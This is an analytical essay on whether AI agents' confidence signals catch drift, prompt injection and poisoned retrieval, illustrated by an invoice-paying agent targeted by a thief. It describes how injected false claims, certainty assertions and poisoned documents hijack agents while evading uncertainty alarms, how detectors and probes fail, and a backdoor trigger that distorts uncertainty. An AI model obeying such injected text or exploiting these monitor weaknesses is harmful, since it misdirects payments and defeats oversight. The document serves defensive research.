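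Some drift, such as the switch from percentages to decimals in Amazon's warehouse data, is hidden in a single task but obvious across many. If on average 20 suppliers change their details each week, independently of one another, the chance of a week with no changes is $e^{-20}$, or about two in a billion. A program that counts changes would therefore soon detect that the nightly copy had stopped, even though every record in it looks normal.

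A program that raises an alarm at every change would raise many false alarms. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) argues that a change matters only if it breaks an assumption the agent's procedure relies on. For example, a new layout for supplier records may look very different without breaking any such assumption. The paper's benchmark therefore includes harmless changes to text and values, to test whether a detector ignores them.

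A database field can change meaning while its entries stay the same. Suppose the payment terms for most suppliers are "30", meaning 30 days from the invoice date, and the database's owner decides that the 30 days now run from delivery. Neither the agent nor a program that monitors every record can detect this change from the database, so the agent will calculate the wrong due dates as confidently as before.

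## Does uncertainty rise when a tool output is written to mislead?

Drift and ordinary faults cause untargeted errors. When the nightly copy of a supplier database goes stale, for example, the errors affect whichever suppliers happened to change banks. A thief who writes to the paying agent wants one particular wrong payment and can rework the text until the agent makes it. The text that succeeds makes the wrong payment look well supported, which also lowers most uncertainty estimates.

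The link can be exact. Suppose the agent gives account $a$ the probability $p(a \mid x)$ after reading text $x$, and its uncertainty is one minus the highest of these probabilities. The most effective text for the thief is

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; p(a_{\text{thief}} \mid x)$$

Once the thief's account is the agent's most likely choice, the uncertainty equals $1 - p(a_{\text{thief}} \mid x)$. Any further change to the text that makes the agent more likely to choose that account lowers the uncertainty by as much as it raises the probability, even if the thief doesn't know that the company monitors uncertainty.

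A thief can also test many drafts on a similar model. If each draft has a 10% chance of misleading the agent without setting off an alarm, the chance that at least one of 20 independent drafts works is $1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$.

*CounterSteer* (2026) ranks attackers' aims by severity. The most serious is to make the agent call a tool the attacker chooses, for example to make an unrequested money transfer. The next is to change one argument of a correct call, such as the account number on a real invoice. The injected text can give the agent instructions or false facts. In a supplier record, a false account number stands out less than an instruction because it looks like any other account number.

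### False claims next to true records

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Too Fast to Doubt?*, measured how false claims affect models' confidence. They tested two versions of TypeSafe AI's Jev, OpenAI's Luna Decisions, and Microsoft Decision-1. All four are decision models, which return a choice and a probability for each option without writing out their reasoning. Each of the 1,440 tasks was a simulated web page with a few records, a comment from an outsider, and two to four buttons. The model had to click the button with the right answer to a calculation, such as a sum or a percentage.

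Every task came in three versions that differed only in the comment. One comment was harmless, one contained a false result, and one contained a false explanation of what the records meant. The true records stayed on the page, so the model could always work out the right answer. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, average confidence and expected calibration error (ECE), all in percent.

| | Harmless comment | False result | False meaning |
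|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 94.8 / 93.0 / 2.2 | 36.8 / 83.4 / 47.2 | 36.6 / 76.0 / 41.1 |
| Jev 1.14 | 96.5 / 95.4 / 1.7 | 80.5 / 86.5 / 6.9 | 27.2 / 79.9 / 52.8 |
| Luna Decisions | 79.0 / 76.6 / 3.4 | 33.8 / 79.4 / 45.7 | 45.0 / 54.8 / 11.8 |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | 93.6 / 90.4 / 3.3 | 43.0 / 89.3 / 46.9 | 40.4 / 79.0 / 38.6 |
| Average | 91.0 / 88.8 / 2.6 | 48.5 / 84.6 / 36.7 | 37.3 / 72.4 / 36.1 |

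Uncertainty rose, but by far less than the error rate. With a false result on the page, average confidence fell by 4 points and accuracy by 42. With a false meaning, confidence fell by 16 points and accuracy by 54. Luna Decisions became slightly more confident when it read a false result, although its accuracy dropped by 45 points. The problem was milder for Jev 1.14, which mostly resisted false results, and for Luna when it read a false meaning, where its confidence fell a good deal.

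The high ECE figures come from sets in which every page was poisoned. If an attacker poisoned only one page in 100, the overall ECE could change by at most two points, so a company that tracked calibration across all its payments would probably not notice the change.

A higher confidence threshold didn't reliably remove the errors. On pages with a false result, 924 of Jev 1.13's decisions had a confidence of at least 80%, and 75% of these were wrong. At a threshold of 95%, 484 decisions passed and 96% were wrong. Raising the threshold had removed a third of the wrong decisions and 91% of the right ones. On harmless pages, the error rate among decisions that passed was 0.7% at the 80% threshold and 0.2% at the 95% threshold. The paying agent in the earlier example needs a probability above 93.6%, so it would be working in this range. The size of the effect varied among the four models.

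Among tasks that a model had answered correctly with the harmless page, the probability of the right answer was lower with the poisoned page in 87% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of claim. But an agent that has only the poisoned page cannot detect this drop, because it doesn't know what the probability would have been with the harmless one.

Easy tasks were not safe either. Of the tasks that Jev 1.13 had got right on the harmless page, false results led it to answer 26% of the easiest and 65% of the hardest wrongly with at least 80% confidence. False meanings showed the opposite pattern, causing such errors on 66% of the easiest tasks and 11% of the hardest. Li and colleagues explain that a model can't check a stated result in one step if the calculation is hard, whereas on an easy task it calculates correctly from the false premise. For example, if a thief convinces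 the paying agent that a discount field uses a different unit, an agent that is good at arithmetic will calculate correctly with that unit and get the wrong discount.

Instructions helped in some cases. Telling the models to ignore all outside information cut the attacks' success rate from 62% to 10% against Jev 1.13, but only from 53% to 42% against Luna. The paying agent couldn't follow such an instruction, because reading suppliers' correspondence is part of its job. Telling the models to weigh outside claims against the records made false results less effective against all four models, but made false meanings more effective against three of them.

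### What brief reasoning restored

OpenAI's chat model GPT-6 Luna has the same base model as Luna Decisions and can reason in writing before it answers. Li and colleagues compared the two on 48 of the tasks, one for each combination of calculation type and difficulty, which gave 96 poisoned pages. They instructed both models to weigh outside claims against the records. Luna Decisions answered 37 of the 96 correctly. GPT-6 Luna answered 92 correctly, after writing fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning on average. Its average response time was 1.94 seconds, compared with 0.29 seconds for Luna Decisions.

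Reasoning accounts for only about half of this improvement. GPT-6 Luna answered 37 of the 96 correctly with the original interface, 66 with the new interface and reasoning switched off, and 92 with the new interface and reasoning switched on. The interface change therefore added 29 correct answers, and reasoning added 26. Without the instruction about outside claims, the corresponding counts were 28, 52 and 80. The benefit of reasoning fits the finding by Kaynar and colleagues that agents fabricated more when they couldn't reason in writing first.

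The conditions favoured reasoning, because the true numbers were on the page and a short calculation could expose the false claim. But if a thief has altered the supplier record itself, the agent will reason correctly from a false account number. The researchers also settled on every false claim before running any model, so nobody adapted the text to a reasoning model. The comparison measures accuracy and doesn't show whether the reasoning model's confidence would fall on the pages it still got wrong.

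### Documents that make a model surer

Many agents search a collection of documents before they answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker who can add documents to the collection can poison what the agent retrieves. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, tested how this affects uncertainty estimates based on token probabilities and repeated samples. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, giving it five retrieved documents with each question. In the poisoned version, two of the five had been generated with an existing attack method to support a wrong answer.

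The poisoned documents made the model more confident. Its average token probability was higher and varied less than with harmless documents, and ten sampled answers were more alike. Semantic entropy falls when samples converge, so this uncertainty estimate moved in the wrong direction. Li and colleagues' decision models, by contrast, became slightly less confident on average.

A true document that stated the answer directly would probably have had the same effect. The harmless articles left the model to combine several facts, while the poisoned ones supplied a ready answer, and the experiment included no documents that were both true and equally direct. An agent's uncertainty should fall when it finds good evidence, so it can rise on false evidence only if that evidence differs from true evidence in something other than how strongly it supports an answer, and a skilled forger removes such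 differences.

Poisoned documents can also make a model give wrong answers to questions it answers correctly without them. Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, took 100 questions about common misconceptions and kept those that each model answered correctly without any documents (74 for GPT-4o and 49 for Llama-3.1-8B). After reading three false passages, each model got 56% to 57% of its questions wrong. The false content explains only part of this, because the models also got 38% and 42% wrong after reading three relevant Wikipedia passages. But wrong answers based on false passages were worded much more definitely, scoring 1.6 points higher than those based on Wikipedia passages on a scale from 0 (hedged) to 2 (definite).

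An unsure agent might look for more information, but this helps only if the additional documents are sound. *VerTox* (2026) added poisoned documents, designed to rank high in search results, and tested two models on 100 questions. With only the original documents, accuracy rose to 0.70 as the models received more of them. With the poisoned documents included, accuracy stayed near 0.30 whether the models read one document or ten.

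### Attention as a warning sign

Ren and colleagues looked for a better signal in the model's attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. For each document, they add up the weights on its tokens over the whole answer and divide by the document's length. They rescale the results into shares that add up to 1 and compute the entropy of those shares. With five documents, the entropy is 1.61 nats if all get equal attention and 0.78 if one gets 80% and the others get 5% each. Attention was more concentrated when some documents were poisoned, so low entropy is the warning sign here.

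Their detector, D-SCAN, is a linear classifier that uses this entropy and related measures of how attention is spread over documents and tokens. On three sets of questions, it separated poisoned from harmless cases with AUROCs of 0.93, 0.83 and 0.91 using ten sampled answers, and 0.87, 0.80 and 0.88 using one. The best alternative was to ask another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 0.85, 0.79 and 0.85. Asking Llama-3.1-8B scored about 0.53, close to chance. D-SCAN also worked, though less well, when the model answered correctly despite the poison. It therefore detects poison rather than errors, which is useful to a company that wants to clean up its documents.

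An attacker might be able to adapt to the detector. All the poisoned documents came from a single attack method, and the paper reports no test against an attacker who knows about the detector. Poisoned documents concentrate attention because they compete with sound ones. If most of the retrieved documents made the same false claim, attention could be spread as evenly as in a harmless case. According to *Ranked but Not Stopped* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an early detector of manipulated images relied on uncertainty, and attacks designed to evade it succeeded.

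The problem is simpler for the agent that pays suppliers. It often reads a single supplier record, and its attention will probably concentrate on the account number whether or not the number is genuine.

### Entropy of tool calls under injection

Evidence on the other side comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use simulated email, banking, travel and chat tools while an attacker plants text in the tool outputs. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) scored the tool calls of three models and checked how well each score separated wrong calls from right ones. The scores were the call's average token entropy, the disagreement among four sampled calls (a simple relative of semantic entropy), and the output of a probe of the model's internal state just before the call, which they trained only on harmless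 runs. The table gives the AUROC for each score.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy, harmless runs | 0.799 | 0.736 | 0.718 |
| Token entropy, prompt injection | 0.819 | 0.763 | 0.723 |
| Disagreement among samples, prompt injection | 0.750 | 0.718 | 0.650 |
| Probe, harmless runs | 0.621 | 0.695 | 0.699 |
| Probe, prompt injection | 0.642 | 0.702 | 0.676 |
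| Probe, system override | 0.575 | 0.431 | 0.621 |

Token entropy ranked wrong calls about as well under prompt injection as in harmless runs. The probe was weaker, and for Qwen2.5-14B it fell below chance in an attack condition called system override, where token entropy still reached 0.758. The only differences that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons were in that condition. A probe trained on ordinary mistakes can therefore fail under attack even when token entropy, which takes less compute, still works.

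These results look incompatible with those of Ren and colleagues until one considers what counts as an error. A call was wrong here if it didn't match the benchmark's reference call, which includes ordinary mistakes such as a badly formatted date. AUROC averages over all wrong calls, so if a share $w$ of them are hijacks, it splits exactly:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = w\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{hijacks}} + (1-w)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{other errors}}$$

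Suppose hijacks make up 10% of the wrong calls and the score ranks them at 0.30, well below chance, while it ranks the other errors at 0.85. The overall figure would still be a respectable 0.795, despite the failure on hijacks. This could explain the similar results with and without injection, but so could a score that works equally well on both kinds of error. Bhandari and Lingthep caution that their labels measure whether a call is correct, not whether an agent is safe.

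*Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied hijacks directly by running nine open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on AgentDojo's banking tasks with four types of injection. The attacks succeeded in 82% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. For the models plotted in the paper, token entropy was higher in hijacked runs than in runs where the agent kept to its task. This is the best evidence that uncertainty can rise when a tool output is written to mislead.

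However, the warning may come too late to stop the attack. In 89% to 100% of the hijacked runs, the agent carried out the attacker's action in the very next step after reading the injected text. The gap in token probabilities between hijacked and normal runs was small at first and grew as the task went on, so the agent could send a payment before its entropy was noticeably high. Average entropy in hijacked runs also differed widely among models. It was 0.034 nats for Gemma 3 and 0.373 for Llama 3, so a threshold that suits one model could be useless for another.

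Zhu and colleagues also trained probes, but on both hijacked and normal runs. These probes reached an AUROC between 0.88 and 1.00 when they read the model's internal state as the tool output arrived. At a 5% false-alarm rate, they caught 86% to 100% of the hijacks. For Qwen3-14B, the share caught fell from 97% to 53% when the probe instead read the state at the point where the model commits to a call.

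A probe trained on harmless runs learns to recognize the model's ordinary mistakes, while one trained on hijacked runs learns to recognize injected text from its effect inside the model. Zhu and colleagues tested their probe of the second kind on further runs with the same four types of attack used in training. Like other detectors trained on examples, such a probe may miss attacks of other types. It may also respond to incidental features of the injected text, a risk that Bhandari and Lingthep note from earlier work. It would have little to detect if an attacker altered an account number without adding an instruction.

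### Ranking hijacks and stopping them

Much of the remaining conflict disappears when we separate ranking answers by confidence from deciding which ones to block. Yao and colleagues tested five systems that sort news articles into four topics and return a probability for each. They injected text naming a wrong topic and counted an answer as hijacked if the system switched to that topic. In four of the five systems, hijacked answers usually had lower confidence than harmless ones, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.90.

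They then set an alarm threshold as a company might, so that at most 5% of answers to harmless articles would trigger it. For the three systems they accessed through a provider, the alarm missed 51% to 70% of the hijacks caused by a plain false note. When the note also included a claim of certainty, the alarm missed 99% to 100%, although ranking answers by low confidence still detected hijacks with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.79. Adding the claim also raised the attack's success rate from 21% to 60% of attempts to 99% to 100%.

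A confidence score can have a high AUROC and still catch no attacks. Suppose the agent states 99% confidence for 94 of 100 genuine payments, 60% for the other six, which have messy paperwork, and 80% for every payment to a thief. Each payment to a thief then ranks as more suspicious than 94% of genuine ones, so the AUROC is 0.94. But an alarm that catches payments at 80% also catches the six messy ones, which exceeds the 5% limit on false alarms. The threshold therefore has to be 60% or lower, and every payment to a thief passes. In the experiment, confidence in harmless answers was mostly close to 100%, and the thresholds were between 62% and 70%.

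The pessimistic agent compares values instead of limiting false alarms, but it faces the same difficulty. It acts differently only if its error bound $\Gamma$ for the altered invoice exceeds 7. Giving that invoice a slightly larger bound than most genuine ones improves the ranking without changing what the agent does.

Results also depended on the system. The fifth system in the main comparison, a small open model called open-bosun, had an AUROC of only 0.55. When the researchers searched 840 combinations of handwritten phrases for the text that made each system most confident in the wrong topic, open-bosun's AUROC fell to 0.20. Its hijacked answers were more confident than its normal ones, so an alarm based on uncertainty would have flagged the harmless articles first. The search needed only the probabilities the system returned. For the three provider-run systems, it improved little on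 the handwritten claim of certainty, because that claim already worked nearly every time.

These were single classifications by systems that had not been told to ignore commands in the text, and a well-defended agent should be harder to hijack. Still, an uncertainty score can be higher on average for wrong actions than for right ones while the threshold in use misses most of the errors that matter. This difference between ranking errors and stopping them may explain why AgentDojo's AUROC values look acceptable while Jev's high-confidence decisions were mostly wrong.

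### Checkers that read the same poison

Asking a second system, or asking the same system again, does not reveal a misleading tool output if every answer relies on the same text. Yao and colleagues gave articles containing the claim of certainty to a second provider-run system, and it chose the attacker's topic in 99% to 100% of the cases where the first had done so. One system also chose the attacker's topic every time it was asked the same question in different words with the options shuffled. An altered supplier record misleads every system in an ensemble that reads it in the same way.

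A checker that looks for supporting evidence can do even worse. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, He (2026) built a question-answering system on British building regulations and added documents with false values, such as a wrong width for an escape stair. With five false passages per question, the attack on the text succeeded for 33 of 150 questions. A separate model then checked whether the cited passages supported each answer and gave its confidence in that verdict.

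On the poisoned collection, this confidence had an AUROC of 0.21, meaning it usually ranked wrong answers above right ones. The false passages fully supported the false answers, so the checker gave its highest confidence to the answers the attacker had planted. Reversing the score would give 0.79, but only someone who already knew that the collection was poisoned would have a reason to reverse it. When the system first removed documents that weren't on an approved list, the AUROC was 0.58, only slightly better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

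The answers gave readers little warning that accuracy had fallen. Among the answers that He could score, poisoning lowered accuracy from 90% to 68%, but the share of strongly worded answers fell only from 63% to 59%. When asked to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, the system gave the top rating to 405 of 427 answers on the clean collection, and its ratings became much less calibrated on the poisoned collection.

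One type of attack presented a fabricated amendment as having replaced the true value, rather than contradicting that value. All 18 answers repeated this claim. Many gave the correct figure and then described it as out of date, so the automatic scoring counted them as correct. Similarly, an agent that received a forged notice of new bank details could quote the supplier's real account number in its log and still pay the thief.

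### Attacks that push confidence down

An attacker may also want an agent to be less confident. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, searched for changes that lower a model's stated confidence, such as synonyms and typos in a question or extra words in the instructions. Their attacks cut average confidence by up to 30%. In the worst case, the model also changed its answer to every question it had originally answered correctly. Common defences were mostly ineffective, and some made the problem worse. The tests used older models, mainly Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, and altered the questions and instructions instead of tool outputs.

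An attacker can change a model's uncertainty estimate without changing its answer. In *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) trained four models to keep the same first choice but spread their probability almost evenly over the answer options whenever a hidden trigger appeared in the prompt. With the simplest trigger, uncertainty rose on 97% to 100% of test questions. The attack requires access to the model's weights, so an attacker couldn't carry it out through a supplier's email alone. But a company that downloads a model from an unknown source could unknowingly install one that has been trained this way.

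These attacks raise $\Gamma$ on genuine invoices, so a pessimistic agent holds payments it should make. In the earlier example, holding a genuine invoice costs 6 and paying an altered one instead of holding it costs 104. An attacker who makes the agent hold 18 genuine invoices therefore does slightly more damage than one who gets a single altered invoice paid. The company may also respond to the backlog by relaxing its threshold, which makes the next altered invoice more likely to be paid.

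## What can cautious action rest on besides the agent's confidence?

Anyone who can write to an agent's tool outputs may be able to raise or lower its confidence. A company can still make the agent cautious by basing some decisions on things those outputs can't change, such as a phone number recorded years ago or a rule about which payments need a signature. Each safeguard requires certain knowledge, and some fail when that knowledge comes from the same tool outputs.

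### Checking with an independent source

Suppose an email announces new bank details for a supplier, and 20% of such emails are forgeries. Before paying, the company phones the supplier on a number it had on file before the email arrived. If the supplier confirms the change, the odds that it is genuine become

$$\frac{P(\text{genuine}\mid\text{confirmed})}{P(\text{forged}\mid\text{confirmed})} = \frac{P(\text{confirmed}\mid\text{genuine})}{P(\text{confirmed}\mid\text{forged})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{genuine})}{P(\text{forged})}$$

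The odds that the change is genuine start at 4 to 1. If suppliers confirm 99% of genuine changes and 1% of forged ones, a confirmation raises the odds to 396 to 1, a probability of 99.7%, which is well above the 93.6% that the paying agent needs in the earlier example. If the same email can fool a second model, that model's approval may leave the odds at 4 to 1.

The benefit disappears if the attacker can also reach the second source. A thief who has replaced the phone number in the supplier record will answer the call and confirm the change. If this happens in more than about 26% of forgeries, a confirmation no longer lifts the probability above 93.6%. The company therefore has to know where its phone number came from and who could have changed it since. Similarly, Lin and colleagues argue that when agents work together, one that accepts another's confident claim takes on the uncertainty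 behind it, often without knowing the source of that uncertainty.

If the agent phones only when it is unsure, a good forgery goes through without a call. A program can instead compare each account number with the one the company last paid, and require a call whenever they differ. This catches an altered record even if the agent is 99.9% confident, but it can't help with the first payment to a new supplier. The arithmetic used here to support such checks relies on invented rates, so a company would have to measure its own.

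### Limiting what a tool output can change

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, a system designed to restrict what untrusted text can do even if it fools a model. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which combines the system with temporal logic, describes how CaMeL works. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the plan and calls the tools. A separate part of the system processes untrusted content, which can change the value of a variable in the plan but can't add a step.

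For an invoice, the plan might be to look up the supplier's account and pay the amount due. An email demanding a second payment then has no effect. But if the plan takes the account number from an email, a thief can still redirect the payment. CaMeL therefore attaches a record to every value, showing where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written as an ordinary function checks the call and these records, then allows or denies the call. The company could deny any payment whose account number did not come from the supplier database.

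This policy doesn't use the model's confidence, but whoever writes it has to know which sources to trust. If a thief has edited the supplier database, the policy allows the payment because the account number came from an approved source. If a supplier really has changed banks and announces it by email, the policy blocks a correct payment. A plan written in advance may also lack the right next step when that step legitimately depends on a tool output.

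### Rules based on consequences

In the earlier example, a correct payment is worth 10 and a wrong one −100. If doing nothing is worth 0 and the account is right with probability $p$, paying is worthwhile only if

$$10p - 100(1-p) > 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p > \frac{100}{110} \approx 90.9\%$$

If a correct payment gains 10 and a wrong one loses 100, paying breaks even at a 90.9% chance of being correct. The paying agent's threshold is slightly higher, at 93.6%, because holding the invoice is worth at least 3. At a true probability of 95%, paying gains 4.5 on average, and at 90% it loses 1, so five points of overconfidence can make a losing payment look profitable. Kaddour and colleagues measured overconfidence of 35 to 77 points before software tasks. Training can reduce overconfidence, but higher stakes leave less room for error. If a wrong payment loses 1,000, the break-even probability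 rises to 99.0%. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is low enough would take 32 correct payments in a row for the 90.9% threshold and 302 for the 99.0% threshold, and the test payments would have to resemble future ones.

A company can avoid this problem by requiring approval for every irreversible action, however confident the agent is. Lin and colleagues describe a version called capability gating, which grants or withholds whole classes of irreversible operations by risk tier before the agent starts. A coarse but reliable tier can limit the worst damage even when confidence estimates for individual actions are inaccurate.

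Someone still has to recognise which actions are irreversible. Opening the wrong file is easy to undo, unlike sending an email to the wrong person, but a tool call doesn't always show whether its effects can be undone. In the earlier example of a payment tool with a broken "test" flag, an agent that classified its own calls would consider the test payment harmless and skip the approval. The company can prevent this by requiring approval for every call to the payment tool, with or without the flag. That rule still wouldn't cover a different tool that gained the ability to move money in an update.

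The value of requiring approval also depends on what the approver can find out. Suppose each approval costs 0.5, 1% of invoices have an altered account number, and stopping one of these saves 104. An approver who catches half of them saves an average of 0.52 per invoice, barely more than the approval costs. An approver who reads the same record as the agent may catch none, while one who phones the supplier should catch most.

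### Asking when several options remain

Requiring approval for everything takes up people's time, so researchers have looked for ways to have robots ask only when necessary. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a method that uses conformal prediction. A language model proposes four next steps for a robot, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a probability, and the system keeps those above a cutoff fitted on 400 earlier scenarios. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

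For example, suppose someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. If the cutoff is 30% and the model gives the plastic bowl 55% and the metal bowl 40%, both options are above the cutoff, so the robot asks which one to use. For tasks with several steps, KnowNo sets its cutoff using the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step in each calibration task. If the correct steps got 90%, 70% and 95%, that task counts as 70%.

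The method guarantees a chosen success rate if new scenarios come from the same distribution as the calibration scenarios and the person always answers correctly. It needed 10% to 24% less human help than the methods it was compared with. It suits ambiguous instructions because they split the model's probability between options. It doesn't suit cases where a supplier record has been altered, because the set can then contain only the thief's account.

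Matsnev tested a method that needs only a prompt. Before each action, the agent rates how incomplete the user's request is, from 0 (fully specified) to 1 (critical details missing), and separately rates its confidence in the action. If the first rating is at least 0.5, the agent must ask the user for clarification. The method uses two ratings because low confidence alone could mean either a vague request or a hard task, and asking the user helps only with a vague request.

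Matsnev removed details from half the household chores in ALFWorld and half the shopping tasks in WebShop, so that one request became "put a mug somewhere". He then used F1 to measure how well five models' questions matched the incomplete requests. F1 combines the share of questions that were needed with the share of incomplete requests that led to a question. The table gives averages over the five models, with the score for asking every time added for comparison.

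| | F1, household chores | F1, shopping |
|---|---|---|
| One confidence rating per step | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| One rating, kept in the agent's log | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Separate rating for incomplete requests | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Asking every time | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The separate rating improved F1 on chores by 73% and 36% over the two alternatives, but it scored only slightly better than asking every time. It did avoid many needless questions on chores, where 68% of its decisions about whether to ask were right, compared with 50% for always asking. On shopping tasks, only 49% were right, and GPT-5.1 had an F1 of 0.15. The extra ratings may also distract the agent, as average task success over all models and benchmarks fell from 28.6% with the simplest prompt to 27.0% with the separate rating.

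Even a perfect rating of the request wouldn't reveal an altered account number, because "pay this invoice today" is a complete request. The user may not know the supplier's bank details either. Lin and colleagues describe a more general rule, in which the agent picks the question it expects to reduce its uncertainty most and asks it if the reduction justifies asking. If two accounts are equally likely, learning which is right removes 1 bit of uncertainty. If a forged email has made the agent 99.9% sure, the expected reduction is at most 0.011 bits, so an agent following the rule probably wouldn't make the phone call that could expose the fraud.

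### The worst case over a set of probabilities

A confidence of 95% can rest on very different amounts of evidence. The agent may have paid 2,000 similar invoices, 1,900 of them correctly, or it may be guessing about a kind of invoice it has never seen. A set of probabilities can represent this difference, for example 94% to 96% for the familiar invoice and 60% to 99% for the new one. The agent then chooses the action whose expected value is best under the least favourable probability in the set $\mathcal{P}$:

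$$a^* = \arg\max_a \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_p[\text{value of } a]$$

Paying the familiar invoice is worth 3.4 in the worst case, more than the lower bound of 3 for holding it. Paying the new invoice is worth −34 in the worst case, so the agent holds it.

As with the pessimism bound, the set must contain the true probability but not be so wide that the agent never pays. If a forged email narrows the set to between 97% and 99.9%, the agent pays. The rule therefore needs a way to build the set without relying on the agent's impression of the evidence.

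Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, propose a basis for caution in an idealised agent. The agent has a list of possible world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards, and gives each model a weight that it updates as evidence comes in. It adds models to a set, starting with the most probable, until their combined weight exceeds a chosen level $\beta$, such as 95%. It then follows the policy whose worst-case value across that set is highest.

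### Deferring to a mentor

An agent this cautious would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, such as an experienced clerk. At each step, the agent randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor according to its beliefs, and uses them to calculate the value the mentor would achieve. It lets the mentor choose the action if this value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero.

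Their safety result concerns any event $E$ that has never happened before. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the initial weight of the true world-model $\mu$. The proof uses a second model that matches the true one until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Its weight starts at $c_E$ times that of the true model, and no observation made before $E$ can change this ratio. If $\beta$ is high enough, the second model always stays in the set. Causing $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either does something else or defers to the mentor.

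This kind of caution works without an uncertainty score that rises in unfamiliar situations or a description of the disaster, but it relies on strong assumptions. The agent's lists must include the true world-model, the mentor's policy and the warning models, and the rewards the agent actually observes must stay above some positive minimum. The calculation is intractable in general, and the required $\beta$ can be extreme. If the true model starts with a weight of 1% and $c_E$ is 0.001, a 95% guarantee requires a $\beta$ of 99.99995%. Cohen and Hutter reply that a long initial period under the mentor's control could make the true model's weight much larger.

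The theorem also covers only events that can be determined from the agent's history and next action. It can cover paying an account that no clerk has approved, but not paying a thief if the log is the same whether or not a thief has altered the record.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, show that having a mentor isn't enough without further assumptions. They measure safety as the product of the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, so an agent that is 99.9% safe on each payment has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 payments. They prove that, in general, an agent must either keep asking the mentor or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an algorithm could learn when mistakes are harmless, how often the agent asks and how much less safe it is than the mentor can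 both approach zero.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) builds on this idea with an agent that asks for help unless its state is close to states it has asked about before. For invoices, this would work only if the distance measure treated a one-digit change in an account number as large.

### Whether intervening would help

The methods so far mostly ask how likely the agent is to fail. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, argue that the decision to step in should depend on how much doing so would change the outcome. For an intervention $i$ at history $h$, they define its advantage as

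$$\tau_i(h) = Q_i(h) - Q_{\text{continue}}(h)$$

where each $Q$ is the expected value of what follows, including costs. Suppose two payments each have a 90% chance of going to the wrong account. Continuing is worth −89 in both cases. One payment is waiting in a queue, and a clerk can stop it at a cost of 0.5, which leaves the 4 that holding is worth. The intervention is then worth 3.5, an advantage of 92.5. The other payment has left the bank and nobody can recall it, so calling the clerk only adds 0.5 to the loss. A score that shows a 90% risk for both payments can't tell the company which one needs the clerk.

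To measure this effect, Zhang and colleagues replayed tasks in ALFWorld to the same point and tried continuing, handing over to an expert, and quitting in turn. They measured regret, the average amount by which the chosen response fell short of the best one. A controller trained to predict failure had a regret of 0.513. Training the same controller on the value of the handover reduced this to 0.094.

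Handing over was the best action in 46% of states with a failure score above 0.7, and quitting was best in 48%. Recalibration again didn't reduce regret, which stayed at 0.318, even though it cut the calibration error of the agent's confidence from 0.463 to 0.006.

They then tested live handovers to GPT-5.4 on 300 new tasks. A system triggered by predicted failure handed over 48% of tasks and succeeded on 37%. A controller trained on the outcomes of interventions handed over 35% and succeeded on 45%. Handing over every task succeeded on 40%. But after costs, the controller's average value was only 0.030 higher than that of immediately quitting every task, on a scale where a success earns 1. The benefit was also small on two sets of reasoning questions, where the only intervention was having the same model check its answer.

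This approach needs a simulator for training, and the controller still can't tell apart two invoices with identical logs. Lin and colleagues point out that handing over is most useful before an irreversible step. Stepping in wastes effort if the agent would have corrected itself. *When to Intervene?* (2026) uses past recoveries and a model's assessment of the current case to predict whether it will. For one agent, based on the model Kimi, the method found 59% of the errors from which the agent wouldn't recover, and 71% of its warnings were right.

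### The cost of too much caution

Interrupting an agent can also ruin a task that was going well. Suppose an agent succeeds in a share $s$ of tasks, and intervening rescues a share $r$ of the failing ones but derails a share $d$ of the others. Intervening in every task changes the success rate by

$$(1-s)\,r - s\,d$$

If intervening rescues 20% of the runs that would have failed ($r$) and breaks 10% of the runs that would have succeeded ($d$), it raises the success rate by 11 points for an agent that succeeds 30% of the time and lowers it by 4 points for one that succeeds 80% of the time. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) found this pattern in experiments with language-model critics. Interventions consistently hurt agents that usually succeeded, in some cases severely, and helped agents that often failed by only about 1 to 3 points.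 The paper recommends running a small pilot to estimate $r$ and $d$ before deployment.

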